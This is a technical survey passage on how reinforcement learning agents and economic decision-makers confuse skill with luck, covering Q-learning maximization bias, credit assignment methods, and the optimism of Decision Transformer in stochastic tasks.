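At first she expects an output of 1 and gets 0. She won't question her own skill, so she concludes that her teammate's is −0.56. That explains 0.56 of the shortfall directly, and she attributes the other 0.44 to having delegated too much to someone so weak. She then delegates less. Her original level of delegation was right, so the change lowers output to −0.44, when she expected 0.44. She blames her teammate again and delegates even less. She stops adjusting only when her opinion of her teammate is low enough to fully explain the poor results. By then, overrating herself by 1 point lowers output by 4 points in every round.

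If the leader had been unable to change how much she delegated, she would have settled at −0.56 and lost nothing. Heidhues and colleagues also prove that the agent ends up further from the truth when mistakes cause larger losses. With a loss of 0.5 per point of mismatch, the leader would settle at −2, and with a loss of 0.9, she would settle at −10.

Underconfidence does less harm because the feedback loop limits its effects. Suppose the leader is certain that her skill is −1. Output is better than she expects, so she credits her teammate and delegates more. Delegating too much lowers output, which is evidence against her high opinion of her teammate. Her belief settles at 0.56, and she loses 0.44 points per round. In examples like this, the loss from underconfidence is always smaller than the underconfidence, while the loss from overconfidence can be any multiple of the overconfidence. Hestermann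 and Le Yaouanq reach the opposite conclusion about which error is worse, because their overconfident agent can leave and can revise its belief about its own ability.

Once her beliefs settle, the overconfident leader has no reason to suspect a problem, because she predicts average output correctly and the remaining variation looks just like the noise she expects. An experiment that made her go back to delegating at 0 would reveal the error, because she would expect an output of −8 and get 0.

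The damage also depends on what she has to decide. Suppose she chose only how hard to work, and the best choice depended on the team's total skill. She would underrate her teammate by exactly as much as she overrates herself, so her estimate of the total would be correct. Her choice would then be correct too, even though she can't tell her ability from her environment.

Heidhues and colleagues assume the inflated belief instead of explaining it, and defend this by citing evidence that people resist lowering their opinion of themselves. They also analyse an agent that is unsure of its ability but overestimates its own contribution to output. That agent becomes just as overconfident, because of the bias in how it records its contribution, not from noise in the outcomes. Experimenters have since tested the loop on people.

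### Agents that stop producing the evidence they need

An error can last without certainty or a biased record. *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I* (Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto, 2026) models an agent that chooses an action x and sees an outcome equal to α + βx plus noise. The agent knows that outcomes have this form and learns α and β by Bayes' rule. If α stands for the agent's ability, β measures how much its action affects the outcome.

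The agent has to vary its action to tell α and β apart. But it chooses its action based on its current beliefs, so the action settles as those beliefs do. A surprising outcome changes the estimate of β in proportion to the gap between the latest action and the average past action. When the gap is small, the estimate changes little, so the next action also changes little and the gap stays small. Kaji and colleagues prove that the variation shrinks too quickly for the agent to learn β. If the agent's action responds smoothly to its beliefs, including those it cannot test with current outcomes, it settles on a wrong value of β with probability 1 for almost every true combination of α and β.

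A firm with sales of α + βx and advertising costs of x²/2 maximizes its profit by setting x to β. If α and β are both 10, the firm might come to believe that α is 26 and β is 8. It would then set x to 8, predict sales of 26 + 64 = 90, and get 10 + 80 = 90. It might instead come to believe that α is −14 and β is 12, set x to 12, and correctly predict sales of 130. Either error reduces its profit from 60 to 58.

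Luck alone can put two firms with the same starting beliefs in these two positions. Noise causes the error, since without it any two different actions would reveal a firm's ability, α, and its influence, β, exactly. But noise can push a firm's view of itself in either direction, and the errors average out if the starting beliefs were accurate. The firm that overrates its ability underrates its influence, and the other firm does the reverse.

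Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026), in *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II*, show that planning ahead doesn't solve the problem for any agent that values future rewards even slightly less than present ones. Such an agent experiments because it knows that information will help it later, but the value of learning more eventually becomes too small to justify enough experimentation. Outside data or experiments that someone else requires could change the result.

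### Effort that changes how much a result reveals

*Rationally Misplaced Confidence* (Lemoine, 2018) removes the ambiguity. Its agents know their environment, keep learning, and eventually find out their true ability, but a group of them can still be wrong on average for a long time, in a predictable direction.

The agent's reward is its effort multiplied by its ability, plus noise whose variance may depend on effort. Dividing the reward by effort gives an estimate of ability whose variance is the noise variance divided by effort squared. Agents that think they have high ability try harder because they expect more reward from each unit of effort. An agent's opinion of its ability therefore affects how much it learns from its next result.

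Suppose two agents have an ability of 20, and each starts with a correct best guess of its ability. One gets lucky and raises its guess to 24, and the other is equally unlucky and lowers its guess to 16. Effort is proportional to the guess, so they now exert 1.2 and 0.8 units of effort. The table uses starting values from Lemoine's simulations and shows how each guess changes if the next result is exactly average for an agent with an ability of 20.

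| Variance of the noise | Lucky agent | Unlucky agent | Average guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't depend on effort | 22.33 | 16.97 | 19.65 |
| Grows with effort squared | 22.67 | 17.33 | 20.00 |
| Grows with the fourth power of effort | 22.97 | 17.75 | 20.36 |

In the first row, the lucky agent tries harder, gets a clearer signal of its ability, and corrects more of its error. The unlucky agent makes little effort and learns little, so it stays too pessimistic, and the average estimate of ability falls below the truth. In the last row, effort adds so much noise that the overconfident agent learns less from its result than the underconfident one. Agents become overconfident on average only if the variance of the noise grows faster than effort squared, so that doubling effort more than quadruples the variance.

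Lemoine simulated a million agents whose noise did not depend on effort. On average, they were right after one period and underconfident from the second onward. The average error peaked in period 4, then fell to 78 percent of that peak by period 10 and 12 percent by period 100. Letting agents plan ahead hardly changed the average guess.

These results depend on each agent starting with a guess close to its own true ability. If all agents instead start out knowing how ability varies in the population but not where they stand, their average error stays at zero. Lemoine considers the first assumption more realistic, because people usually have some idea of their own ability. But no agent can use the result to correct itself, because it doesn't know whether its current guess is too high or too low.

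There is little direct evidence on whether effort adds enough noise to make real people overconfident. Long-haul truckers overestimate on average how far they will drive in the coming week, and the error shrinks only slowly with experience. Lemoine argues that this would fit the theory if truckers who try harder have much more variable weeks, but the data don't include effort.

Feedback can create the same imbalance. If a manager explains poor results in detail but says little about good ones, unlucky employees learn that luck hurt their results, but lucky employees don't learn that it helped theirs. Employees become overconfident on average even though the manager never misleads them.

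### Which of these conditions an artificial learner would meet

The models make different assumptions about where the error comes from and what could correct it.

| Model | Source of the error | Can the agent identify its ability? | How it affects its own data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hestermann and Le Yaouanq | Starting belief | Only if the environment changes | Stays or leaves |
| Heidhues and colleagues | Certainty about ability | No, because it never reconsiders | Adjusts its action to its beliefs |
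| Kaji and colleagues | Luck | Only if it keeps varying its action | Settles on one action |
| Lemoine | Luck | Yes, with enough data | Tries harder when confident |

An artificial learner could easily start with a wrong belief about its ability. A language model, for example, begins reinforcement learning with expectations from human text and earlier training, which may not match its actual ability. The learner is less likely to start out absolutely certain of such a belief, but a belief that never affects the reward could be just as hard to change as one held with certainty.

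Whether the learner can identify its ability depends on how varied its training is. Like the agent that never moves, an agent that trains in one simulator, or on one fixed set of problems, could forecast its success there perfectly and still overestimate how well it would do elsewhere. Training across environments of different difficulty gives it a chance to separate its own ability from the effect of the environment. An agent whose only self-model is a value function has no separate estimates of ability and environment, so it can't mistake the effect of one for the effect of the other, but its forecasts may still fail in a new environment.

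Learners also differ in how much they control their own data. In RLVR the developer usually chooses the problems, so a model can't avoid hard ones. Agents that act in an environment produce their own data, but many reinforcement learning methods make them try random actions. Those actions are the required experiments that the team leader and the advertising firm lacked, as long as they don't become rare too quickly. Kaji and colleagues still say their results cover AI agents, because an agent built to maximise each period's reward has no reason to experiment.

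Lemoine's mechanism requires a learner that tries harder when it is confident and learns more from clearer signals. A model that spends more computation on problems it expects to solve would meet the first condition. The simple value-learning rule doesn't meet the second, because it moves the estimate by the same fraction of every surprise, however informative the result.

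## How reinforcement learning algorithms separate skill from luck

Whether luck inflates an agent's self-model depends on how its algorithm uses rewards. Policy gradient methods adjust the policy directly, and the effects of luck on those adjustments cancel out on average. Q-learning estimates what each action is worth and uses the highest estimate, so the same noise tends to make its estimates too high. Other methods try to remove the effect of luck from each result before the agent learns from it.

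### Why luck cancels out of a policy gradient

Suppose an agent chooses between lever A, which gives a reward of 1, and lever B, which gives 0. After either pull, a coin flip adds 10 to the reward if it lands heads. The agent observes only the total, and it currently pulls A 80 percent of the time.

Let a single number θ set the policy, so that the chance of pulling A is p = σ(θ), where σ is the logistic function. After each game, a policy gradient method changes θ in proportion to

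(reward − baseline) × score.

The score is the direction that makes the action just taken more likely. It equals 1 − p = 0.2 after A and −p = −0.8 after B. The baseline is the expected reward, 0.8 + 5 = 5.8.

| Lever and coin | Probability | Reward | Reward minus baseline | Push toward A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, heads | 0.4 | 11 | +5.2 | +1.04 |
| A, tails | 0.4 | 1 | −4.8 | −0.96 |
| B, heads | 0.1 | 10 | +4.2 | −3.36 |
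| B, tails | 0.1 | 0 | −5.8 | +4.64 |

In half of all games the push goes the wrong way, because the agent learns to avoid A after an unlucky flip or to favour B after a lucky one. But the average push, weighted by probability, is +0.16, the same as it would be without the coin.

The coin doesn't depend on the lever, so its average contribution is the average reward from the coin times the average score. The average score is p(1 − p) − (1 − p)p = 0, so the coin contributes nothing on average. The agent gets lucky with A four times as often as with B, but each lucky flip with A moves the policy only a quarter as far.

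The baseline cancels for the same reason, so a baseline of 0 or 1,000 would also give an average push of 0.16. Mesnard and colleagues note that the baseline can be any function of what the agent knew before it acted, but that including something the action affected generally biases the update.

The coin does change the variance of the push, raising its standard deviation from 0.24 to 2.01. As a result, estimating the average push to within half its size, with a margin of two standard errors, takes about 2,500 games with the coin, compared with 36 without it.

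A single run can therefore go wrong even though the average is right. If the two levers gave the same average reward, the average push on θ would be zero, but individual pushes would still move θ up and down. The agent could end up nearly always pulling A in one run and nearly always pulling B in another. Each agent would act as if its lever were better, though there would be no tendency across runs to overestimate rewards. The guarantee that the average is right also applies only to the plain policy gradient, and methods that clip or rescale the updates, such as GRPO, can lose it.

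### How taking a maximum turns noise into optimism

Q-learning keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the value of each action a in each situation s. When the action brings a reward r and leads to a new situation s′, the algorithm moves the estimate toward

r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where the maximum runs over the actions available next and γ, a number below 1, discounts later rewards. The maximum stands for the agent doing the best it can from then on. But an action can have the highest estimate because it is good or because it has been lucky.

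Suppose ten actions are all worth exactly 0, the noise in each reward has a standard deviation of 1, and the agent has tried each action 25 times. Each action's average reward then has a standard error of 0.2. The largest of ten independent normal errors is on average 1.54 standard errors above zero, so the action with the highest average appears to be worth about 0.31. This is the same selection effect as in the slot machine example in the first section, but here it occurs within the learning rule.

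Doubling the noise doubles the error, and quadrupling the number of samples halves it. The error rises from 0.11 with two actions to 0.50 with a hundred. *ADDQ* (2025) proves a matching result for Q-learning itself. With k equally good actions and normally distributed rewards of standard deviation σ, the expected overestimate after n episodes is at least on the order of σ√(k log k)/√n.

Q-learning then copies the error into the values of earlier situations. *Deep Double Q-learning* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025) describes this as a feedback loop. If every maximum were 0.31 too high and γ were 0.95, the errors would add up to 0.95 × 0.31/0.05, or nearly 6.

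Q-learning can greatly overestimate the value of bets in roulette, a game of pure chance. In *Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt (2010) had the algorithm learn the values of 170 one-dollar bets and of walking away, which is worth nothing. Nearly every bet loses 5.3 cents on average. After 100,000 trials, each of which updated every estimate, Q-learning valued each bet at between $22.63 and $22.67. With a discount factor of 0.95, an agent that kept betting forever would lose about $1.05 on average in discounted terms.

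Q-learning eventually reaches the correct values under standard conditions, but this can take a very long time. Van Hasselt's step sizes shrank as 1/n, where n is the number of updates. With those steps and a discount of 0.95, an existing error shared by all the bets shrinks only as n^(−0.05), so halving it takes about a million times as many trials. Step sizes that shrank more slowly brought the values down to about $9.60 after the same 100,000 trials.

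An agent that overvalues gambles may also seek them out. *Addressing Maximization Bias in Reinforcement Learning with Two-Sample Testing* (2022) reruns a textbook example by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto. Going right ends the game with a reward of 0. Going left leads to many further actions, each with an average reward of −0.1 and a standard deviation of 1. Going left is therefore worse on average, but random exploration makes the agent do it at least 5 percent of the time. After 500 episodes, a Q-learning agent still went left at nearly twice that minimum rate.

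To test whether noise causes overestimation, *Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator* (2025) added random errors with an average of zero to the estimates used in each update. When the update used the maximum estimate, the learned values settled above the correct ones. The experiment also included SARSA, which updates using the value of the actions the policy would actually take instead of the maximum, so the added errors cancel on average.

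Values can also be inflated when the rewards aren't noisy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) points out that any method makes estimation errors while the true values are unknown. It cites an early analysis by Thrun and Schwartz of errors spread evenly between −ε and ε. With m actions, the overestimate in one update can reach γε(m − 1)/(m + 1), which is 0.82γε for ten actions. A neural network that approximates values imperfectly can therefore overestimate them even in a game with no randomness, so inflated values in a noisy game are not enough to show that luck caused them.

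### Double Q-learning and later corrections

Van Hasselt's remedy learns two sets of estimates, A and B, from separate experience. When the algorithm updates A, it uses A to pick the best next action but takes that action's value from B. An action that was lucky in A's data is no more likely than any other to have been lucky in B's. In the example with ten worthless actions, the value taken from B is 0 on average, so the bias of 0.31 disappears.

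This method can underestimate when the actions differ in value. Suppose one action is worth 1 and another 0, and A picks the wrong one 20 percent of the time. The value from B then averages 0.8, below the 1 that the best action would earn. Van Hasselt counts this as an underestimate because the goal is to learn the best achievable value. But 0.8 is the correct forecast of what the agent would earn by following A's choices. The match is less exact in the full algorithm, because estimates feed into one another and because the agent in van Hasselt's experiments acted on the average of A and B.

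Applying the idea to neural networks has been harder. Double DQN trains one network to estimate values and uses an older copy of that network to check them. The copy shares many of the original's errors, so some overestimation remains. Nagarajan and colleagues trained two sets of estimates on different batches of experience and used each to check the other. Across 57 Atari games, their version reduced overestimation further than Double DQN and scored higher on 47.

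Other corrections combine estimates differently. *Maxmin Q-learning* (2020) takes the lowest of several estimates for each action, then picks the action whose lowest estimate is highest. The paper notes that averaging the estimates can't remove the bias completely, because the average of several positive biases is still positive. Zhu and Rigotti (2021), in *Self-correcting Q-Learning*, use the difference between an agent's successive estimates to counteract the optimism, with a parameter β that sets the strength of the correction. They prove that some value of β removes the bias exactly in a simplified setting, but nobody can know that value in advance. They recommend larger values when rewards are noisier.

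The method in *Addressing Maximization Bias in Reinforcement Learning with Two-Sample Testing* has a similar adjustable setting, the significance level of a test that compares the actions' estimated values. At a level of 0.5, the method is ordinary Q-learning. At 0.10 or below, it came close to the best possible behaviour in Sutton and Barto's example. Researchers are still looking for better corrections, and *Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning* (2026) considers agents with very many actions to choose from.

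### Whether an overestimated value is an overrated self

An overestimated value is an inflated self-model if it exceeds what the agent itself will earn. Nagarajan and colleagues measure overestimation this way, comparing the estimates with the return of the policy that always takes the agent's highest-valued action, rather than with what a perfect player would earn. An agent that still makes random exploratory moves may also earn less than its estimates because of those moves, even when the rewards contain no noise.

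But the estimate doesn't show what the agent is wrong about. The roulette agent's $22 estimate could come from overestimating its own betting skill or how much the wheel pays, since a value function doesn't separate the two.

The betting agent overestimated its control mainly in the choice between betting and leaving, which it overrated by more than $22. It valued all 170 bets within four cents of one another, so it had learned almost no preference for a lucky number. The agent with ten worthless actions instead overrates its choice among those actions. Its best-looking action seems 0.31 better than the average of the ten, and it overrates its reward by the same amount.

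This is the clearest case so far of noise alone inflating a self-model. The learning rule gives good and bad surprises the same step size, and the agent doesn't have to start with an inflated self-model. The bias comes from taking a maximum, which many algorithms don't do. GRPO, for example, uses a group average instead, so training language models with it doesn't introduce this bias.

### Judging an action after the luck is known

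Suppose the baseline in the lever and coin example could use the result of the flip. It would be 10.8 after heads and 0.8 after tails. Pulling A would then always count as 0.2 better than expected, and pulling B as 0.8 worse. The average push would still be 0.16, but its standard deviation would drop from 2.01 to 0.24, its value without the coin.

The agent's action must not influence the information the baseline uses. If the baseline also took the agent's choice of lever as input, it would predict the reward perfectly, so every action would appear to make no difference and the agent would learn nothing. Designers sometimes choose this information by hand. Mesnard and colleagues mention a StarCraft II agent whose baseline used the opponent's private observations during training.

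Mesnard and colleagues' own method, counterfactual credit assignment, learns which information to use. A network reads the whole game, including what happened after the action, and produces a summary. Training rewards the summary for helping to predict the total reward and penalises it for helping a second network guess the agent's action. The summary should then be left with information about luck. They prove that if the summary is independent of the action, given what the agent knew at the time, the policy update stays unbiased and the variance of the estimated advantage is no higher than with an ordinary baseline.

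Mesnard and colleagues tested the new method on a task where the agent sees a whole number from −10 to 10 and should answer with the same number. The reward is minus the squared difference between the two, plus noise. The ordinary policy gradient did much worse as the noise increased, while the new method was largely unaffected. With very little noise, though, the new method lost performance. Its summary still contained some information about the action, so the agent attributed part of its results to chance when its own actions had caused all of them. Weakening the penalty made this problem much worse. Filtering out luck imperfectly can therefore make an agent underestimate its control. They compare the extreme case, in which the agent treats every outcome as luck, to learned helplessness.

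In a second task, the agent could pick up a key in the first room, collect ten apples in the next, and use the key to open a door in the last room for a reward of 1. In the noisy version, each apple was worth either 1 or 10, with one value chosen at random for all the apples in an episode. A standard actor-critic method, which learns a policy together with a value function, needed about 3 billion steps before it opened the door 80 percent of the time. Counterfactual credit assignment learned to do so quickly and consistently. When apples were always worth 1, both methods solved the task.

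### Splitting a return into skill and luck

Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, give luck an exact definition. They treat the environment as a second player, called nature, that chooses what happens after each of the agent's actions. Nature's moves have advantages just as the agent's do. If V is the value of a situation, the luck in a move by nature is the value of where the agent ends up minus the value it could have expected on average after its action. The return G of any game is then

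G = V(s₀) + Σ γ^t (A_t + γB_t),

where V(s₀) is the value at the start, A_t is the advantage of the agent's action at step t, and B_t is the luck that follows it.

In one of their small examples, the game has a one-half probability of ending immediately with no reward. Otherwise the agent chooses between "up", which gives a reward of 1, and "down", which gives 0. If the agent chooses at random and γ is 1, the state where it chooses has a value of 0.5 and the start state has a value of 0.25.

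| What happens | Starting value | Luck | Skill | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The game ends at once | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| The agent gets to choose and goes up | 0.25 | +0.25 | +0.50 | 1 |
| The agent gets to choose and goes down | 0.25 | +0.25 | −0.50 | 0 |

The skill term measures only how an action compares with what the same agent usually does. Suppose an agent always goes up, and that for this agent the state where it can choose has a value of 1 and the start has a value of 0.5. When it wins, the formula attributes 0.5 of the return to starting value, 0.5 to luck and none to skill, even though the agent plays perfectly. Its lasting ability is part of the starting value, where it is mixed with how easy the environment is. An agent could therefore divide every return correctly into skill and luck and still be unable to tell whether it is good or its environment is easy, which is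 the ambiguity in Hestermann and Le Yaouanq's model.

Pan and Schölkopf use the formula to evaluate one policy from games played under another. Leaving out the luck term then distorts the values. Suppose the data come from the agent that chooses at random and the goal is to evaluate the one that always goes up. The true starting value is 0.5, but their equations without the luck term give 0.33. In this example the estimate can only be too low, so confusing luck with skill makes the evaluated policy look worse than it is.

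They compared versions of the method with and without the luck term on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games. Each agent trained for 10 million frames, with 20 runs per setting. These are the average scores when updates looked 32 steps ahead:

| Game | Random transitions? | Without luck term | With luck term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | Yes | 215 | 269 |
| Freeway | Yes | 58.8 | 62.9 |
| Seaquest | Yes | 822 | 1,225 |
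| Breakout | No | 8,120 | 7,372 |
| Space Invaders | No | 12,560 | 14,970 |

The luck term helped in all three random games. In Breakout the difference is small compared with the variation between runs. Pan and Schölkopf suggest it helped in Space Invaders because the agent can't see everything relevant, so some events look random to it. To estimate luck, the agent has to learn a model of how the game responds, which raised training time from about 2 hours to about 15.

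### Replaying a game with different actions

*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) runs the comparison in a simulator. After a game, the method replays it with some of the agent's actions resampled from its policy. The replay reuses the original random events while it follows the original path, and draws new ones where the paths differ. The difference between the two outcomes therefore reflects mostly the actions, not luck.

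When several actions contributed to a result, the method divides the credit using Shapley values, a rule from game theory. The replay replaces the actions one at a time, and each action's credit is the average change in the result from replacing it, across all possible orders of replacement. Suppose an agent chooses at random, first picking a branch and later making a final choice. On the skill branch, the right final choice earns a reward of 1 and the wrong one earns nothing. On the luck branch, a coin flip immediately after the first action gives a reward of 1 or nothing.

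After a win on the skill branch, the average outcome of a replay is 0.5 if only the final choice is replaced, 0.75 if only the first action is replaced, and 0.5 if both are. Replacing the final choice lowers the average outcome by 0.5 if it is replaced first and by 0.25 if it is replaced second, so its credit is the average of the two, 0.375. The same calculation gives the first action a credit of 0.125. The credits add up to 0.5, which is how far the win exceeded the agent's average result. After a win on the luck branch, the final choice gets no credit because replacing it doesn't affect the outcome. Among the methods that Li and colleagues compared on a version of this problem, only theirs and the ordinary advantage gave that choice exactly zero credit.

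Li and colleagues' main test extends the problem to 100 steps, with two actions available at each. The first action picks the branch, and on the skill branch only the final action matters after that. The luck branch gives a reward of about 0.9 half the time. Choosing the skill branch and finishing correctly earns twice as much reward on average, a difference of about 0.45 after discounting. They also add independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to every reward. They discuss σ = 0 and σ = 3, and their plots extend to σ = 100.

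Even a σ of 3 is severe. Over 100 steps, the noise gives the discounted total a standard deviation of about 29. If an agent used all 3,000 allowed episodes to compare the total scores of the two branches, the standard error of the estimated difference would be about 1.0, more than twice the true difference.

Li and colleagues ran each method 50 times at each noise level. Without noise, several existing methods matched or beat the new one. Hindsight Credit Assignment failed even then, because it infers credit from the final observation, which is the same on both branches. At σ = 3, the new method beat all ten alternatives. REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient method, and PPO, a widely used variant that limits how far each update can move the policy, both failed. The other methods, including counterfactual credit assignment, got worse.

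In a simpler task, only the first of 100 actions affected the final reward, and every reward had noise with a standard deviation of 10. The new method succeeded in all of its runs, REINFORCE in about 58 percent and PPO in about 5 percent. Li and colleagues describe REINFORCE as drifting at random, as an unbiased update does when the noise is much larger than the signal. They attribute PPO's failure to noisy advantage estimates repeatedly triggering its limit on updates.

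The new method needs a simulator that can restart from any point, and each replay takes about as much computation as another game. In the simpler task, it used 75% fewer episodes than PPO but only 50% fewer simulated steps. Li and colleagues tested it only on small problems and left Atari games to future work.

### Credit assignment and self-assessment

The experiments on separating skill from luck measure how much reward agents earn, how reliably they learn the right actions, and how quickly. None of the reported results compares an agent's forecast of its return with the return it got, and success at the task doesn't show that the forecast was accurate. In the coin example, a baseline of 1,000 gave the same average update as the correct baseline of 5.8, so a policy gradient agent can learn the right lever while greatly overestimating its reward. Such a baseline would slow learning, so fast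 learning is weak evidence against very large errors, but small ones could easily go unnoticed.

The finished agent also needn't include the part of the algorithm that recognises luck. In Mesnard and colleagues' method, the network that summarises the game takes events from after the action as input, so it can be used only during training. The resulting policy may choose well without any record of how much luck contributed to its past rewards.

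Li and colleagues' main test nearly measures an agent's sense of control, but it defines success using only the steps where the agent's action matters. A run succeeds if the agent picks the best action at those steps more than 90 percent of the time, for 200 episodes in a row. It could succeed even if the agent developed strong habits at the dozens of steps where its action does nothing. Those habits alone wouldn't prove a mistake, since they don't reduce its reward. A better test would check whether the advantages the agent has learned for the steps where its action does nothing, which should be zero, grow as σ increases.

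## Agents that copy whatever preceded high reward

An agent can avoid the credit assignment problem by copying the actions that preceded high reward in records of past episodes. Because it never estimates how much those actions contributed to the reward, it may copy lucky actions as readily as skilful ones.

### Asking for a high return

*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) introduced the best-known agent of this kind, a transformer (the type of neural network behind language models) trained on recorded episodes. It learned to predict each recorded action from the recent history and the return, which is the total reward from that step to the end of the episode. To use the network as an agent, someone sets a high target return. The network outputs an action that went with such a return in the records, the program subtracts any resulting reward from the target, and the cycle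 repeats. On Atari games and other tests, this matched or beat leading methods for learning from fixed records. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that a small, simple network does about as well on most robot-movement tasks, so the method's strength seems to come from the target return rather than the transformer.

Those tests involve little chance. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, designed a gambling task where the method fails. The agent makes a single choice among three actions:

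- The safe action always pays 1.
- Gamble A pays 1 half the time and −6 otherwise, for an average of −2.5.
- Gamble B averages −5, although it sometimes pays a positive amount other than 1.

The records come from an agent that chose each action a third of the time. Bayes' rule gives the share of each action among episodes with return R:

P(action | R) = P(R | action) × P(action) / P(R).

For a return of 1, the numerator is 1 × 1/3 for the safe action, 1/2 × 1/3 for gamble A, and 0 for gamble B. The safe action therefore makes up two-thirds of the episodes with that return, and gamble A makes up the rest. An agent with a target of 1 copies those proportions and gets an average return of 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) = −0.17, although the safe action always returns 1. If its target is the return that only gamble B can produce, it always picks gamble B and gets an average return of −5.

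More data wouldn't help, because this calculation already uses the exact probabilities. The error comes from using only episodes with a return of 1, which exclude every loss on gamble A. Paster and colleagues prove that an agent can reliably reach a target only if selecting the episodes that reached it leaves the environment's probabilities unchanged. Here, that selection raises gamble A's observed success rate from 50 to 100 percent.

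The result also depends on how often each action appears in the records. If they contained nine plays of gamble A for every safe choice, the agent would gamble 82 percent of the time. If only one action can reach the target, the agent always picks it, however rarely it works. *Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which one action has a 1 percent chance of a reward of 100 and another always gives a reward of 10. An agent with a target of 100 always takes the first action, even though its average reward is only 1.

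### An optimistic driver

*Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (Villaflor, Huang and colleagues, 2022) tested the problem on a simulated car that follows another car for ten seconds. Half the time, the car in front speeds away. Otherwise it brakes at the last possible moment and stops just before the 70-metre mark. The following car can't tell which will happen. It earns reward for the distance it covers and loses 100 if it crashes.

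When given the highest recorded return as its target, Decision Transformer crashed every time the car in front braked. The highest returns came from trips where the car in front sped away, so the agent drove as if that car would always speed away.

Villaflor and colleagues' method, SPLT, trains one model of the car's behaviour and a separate model of how its surroundings respond. It simulates up to 256 combinations of the two and picks the behaviour whose worst simulated outcome is best.

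| Driver | Average return | Trips without a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer, highest recorded return as target | 28.5 | 50% |
| Decision Transformer, best recorded driver's average as target | 68.9 | 100% |
| Decision Transformer, target tuned by hand | 73.4 | 100% |
| Plain imitation of the records | 58.0 | 100% |
| SPLT | 78.5 | 100% |

A lower target prevents the crashes, but finding a good one took trial and error in the simulator. SPLT needs no target, though planning for the worst case can make it too cautious. It would choose a certain reward of 1 over a coin flip between 10 and nothing.

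The evidence from CARLA, a more realistic driving simulator, is weaker. In an unfamiliar town, Decision Transformer with the highest target completed 92.0 percent of routes, compared with 95.3 percent for plain imitation and 96.3 percent for SPLT. However, Decision Transformer's success rate varied by about 7 points between training runs. On a harder set of routes, it scored 63.4, compared with 51.7 for plain imitation.

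### Taking luck out of the target

Paster and colleagues' method, ESPER, still gives the agent a target return, but it sorts the recorded episodes into groups and replaces each episode's return with its group's average. Training rewards the grouping for helping to predict the agent's actions and penalises it for helping to predict what the environment did next, so the groups should reflect what the agent did rather than how lucky it was. In the gambling task, each action gets its own group, with average returns of −5, −2.5 and 1. Only the safe action is now paired with a return of 1, so an agent given that target always chooses it.

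In their experiments, ESPER earned 1.0 on the gambling task, while Decision Transformer earned at most −0.02 with any target. In a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, where new tiles appear at random, ESPER won 81 percent of games and Decision Transformer won 57 percent. Training on all 5 million steps instead of 5 percent of them didn't help Decision Transformer, but it brought ESPER's results closer to its targets. A standard method that learns action values also earned 1.0 on the gambling task and won 70 percent of the 2048 games. Such methods average over good and bad luck, so they don't need a special correction here.

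Yang and colleagues object that ESPER ignores randomness in rewards and may merge very different behaviours that have the same average return. Their method gives the policy a summary of the future that contains no information about chance events, then picks the summary with the highest predicted return. They prove that, if learning is perfect, the predicted return equals the agent's true average return. Such an agent's self-model would not be inflated. *ACT* (2023) replaces the target return with a target advantage, and won all its games of 2048.

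### When copying success is safe

Developers often train language models in a similar way, by sampling many answers and training the model to imitate the successful ones. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) argues that this is a cautious way to improve a policy, as long as "success" means what the developer wants.

The argument is easiest to follow for a single choice. Let π(a) be the chance that the old policy takes action a, Q(a) the chance of success after a, and V the old policy's overall success rate. By Bayes' rule, the share of a among the successes is

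π(a) × Q(a) / V.

Copying the successes therefore makes an action more common exactly when it succeeds more often than average. The new success rate is the average of Q² divided by V, which exceeds V by Var(Q)/V. Russo calls the proportional gain, Var(Q)/V², action-influence, and it can't be negative. Russo also proves that in longer tasks the new policy is at least as likely as the old one to succeed from every situation.

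An example from Yang and colleagues shows how this fits with the criticism. One lever pays out 90 percent of the time and another 10 percent, but the better lever was pulled in only a tenth of the recorded trials. The two levers are equally common among the successes, so a policy that copies the successes picks each half the time. Yang and colleagues count this as a failure because the agent wins 50 percent of the time when it could win 90 percent. But the old policy won only 18 percent of the time. If the agent collects new records and copies its successes again, its win rate rises to 82 percent, and another round raises it to 89 percent.

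When this method fails, it is usually because the policy barely changes. In Russo's example, two levers succeed 49.5 and 50.5 percent of the time, and the old policy uses them equally. Training a new policy to copy the old one's successes raises the success rate from 50 to 50.005 percent, a hundredth of the possible gain.

Outcome noise makes this caution worse. With levers that pay out 90 and 10 percent of the time, each round multiplies the odds of choosing the better one by 9. If coin flips replaced half the results, those rates would become 70 and 30 percent, and each round would multiply the odds by only 2.3. So when success matches the objective, noise slows the agent's learning but doesn't make it favor gambles.

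Copying success becomes dangerous when success means an unusually high return. Russo imagines 100 levers. One reliably pays about 0.9, and the others average 0.5 but often pay close to 0 or 1. If success means a payout above 0.8, the reliable lever succeeds 92 percent of the time and a typical unreliable one 30 percent, so copying success strongly favours the reliable lever. Raising the threshold to 0.99 lowers those rates to 1.5 and 6.4 percent, and copying success then favours the unreliable levers.

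A developer can avoid this by scaling returns to lie between 0 and 1 and counting each episode as a success with a probability equal to its scaled return. If the choice is between a certain return of 10 and a 1 percent chance of 100, the safe action would count as a success 10 percent of the time and the gamble 1 percent. If the records contained both actions equally often, the agent would choose the safe one 91 percent of the time.

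The gambling task supports both Russo's guarantee and Paster and colleagues' criticism. Random play loses 2.17 on average and an agent with a target of 1 loses 0.17, so copying success improves on the records but falls short of the best action. When the target is gamble B's winning payout, the agent loses 5, which is worse than random play. Russo's guarantee covers cases where success matches the objective and the agent is compared with the policy that produced the records. Paster and colleagues' criticism applies when chance affects the outcome and the agent either needs to find the best policy or has a target that depends on luck.

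The guarantee also assumes exact learning. Successful episodes contain more lucky situations than the agent will meet later, and Russo notes that the new policy can copy the actions taken in them but cannot reproduce the luck.

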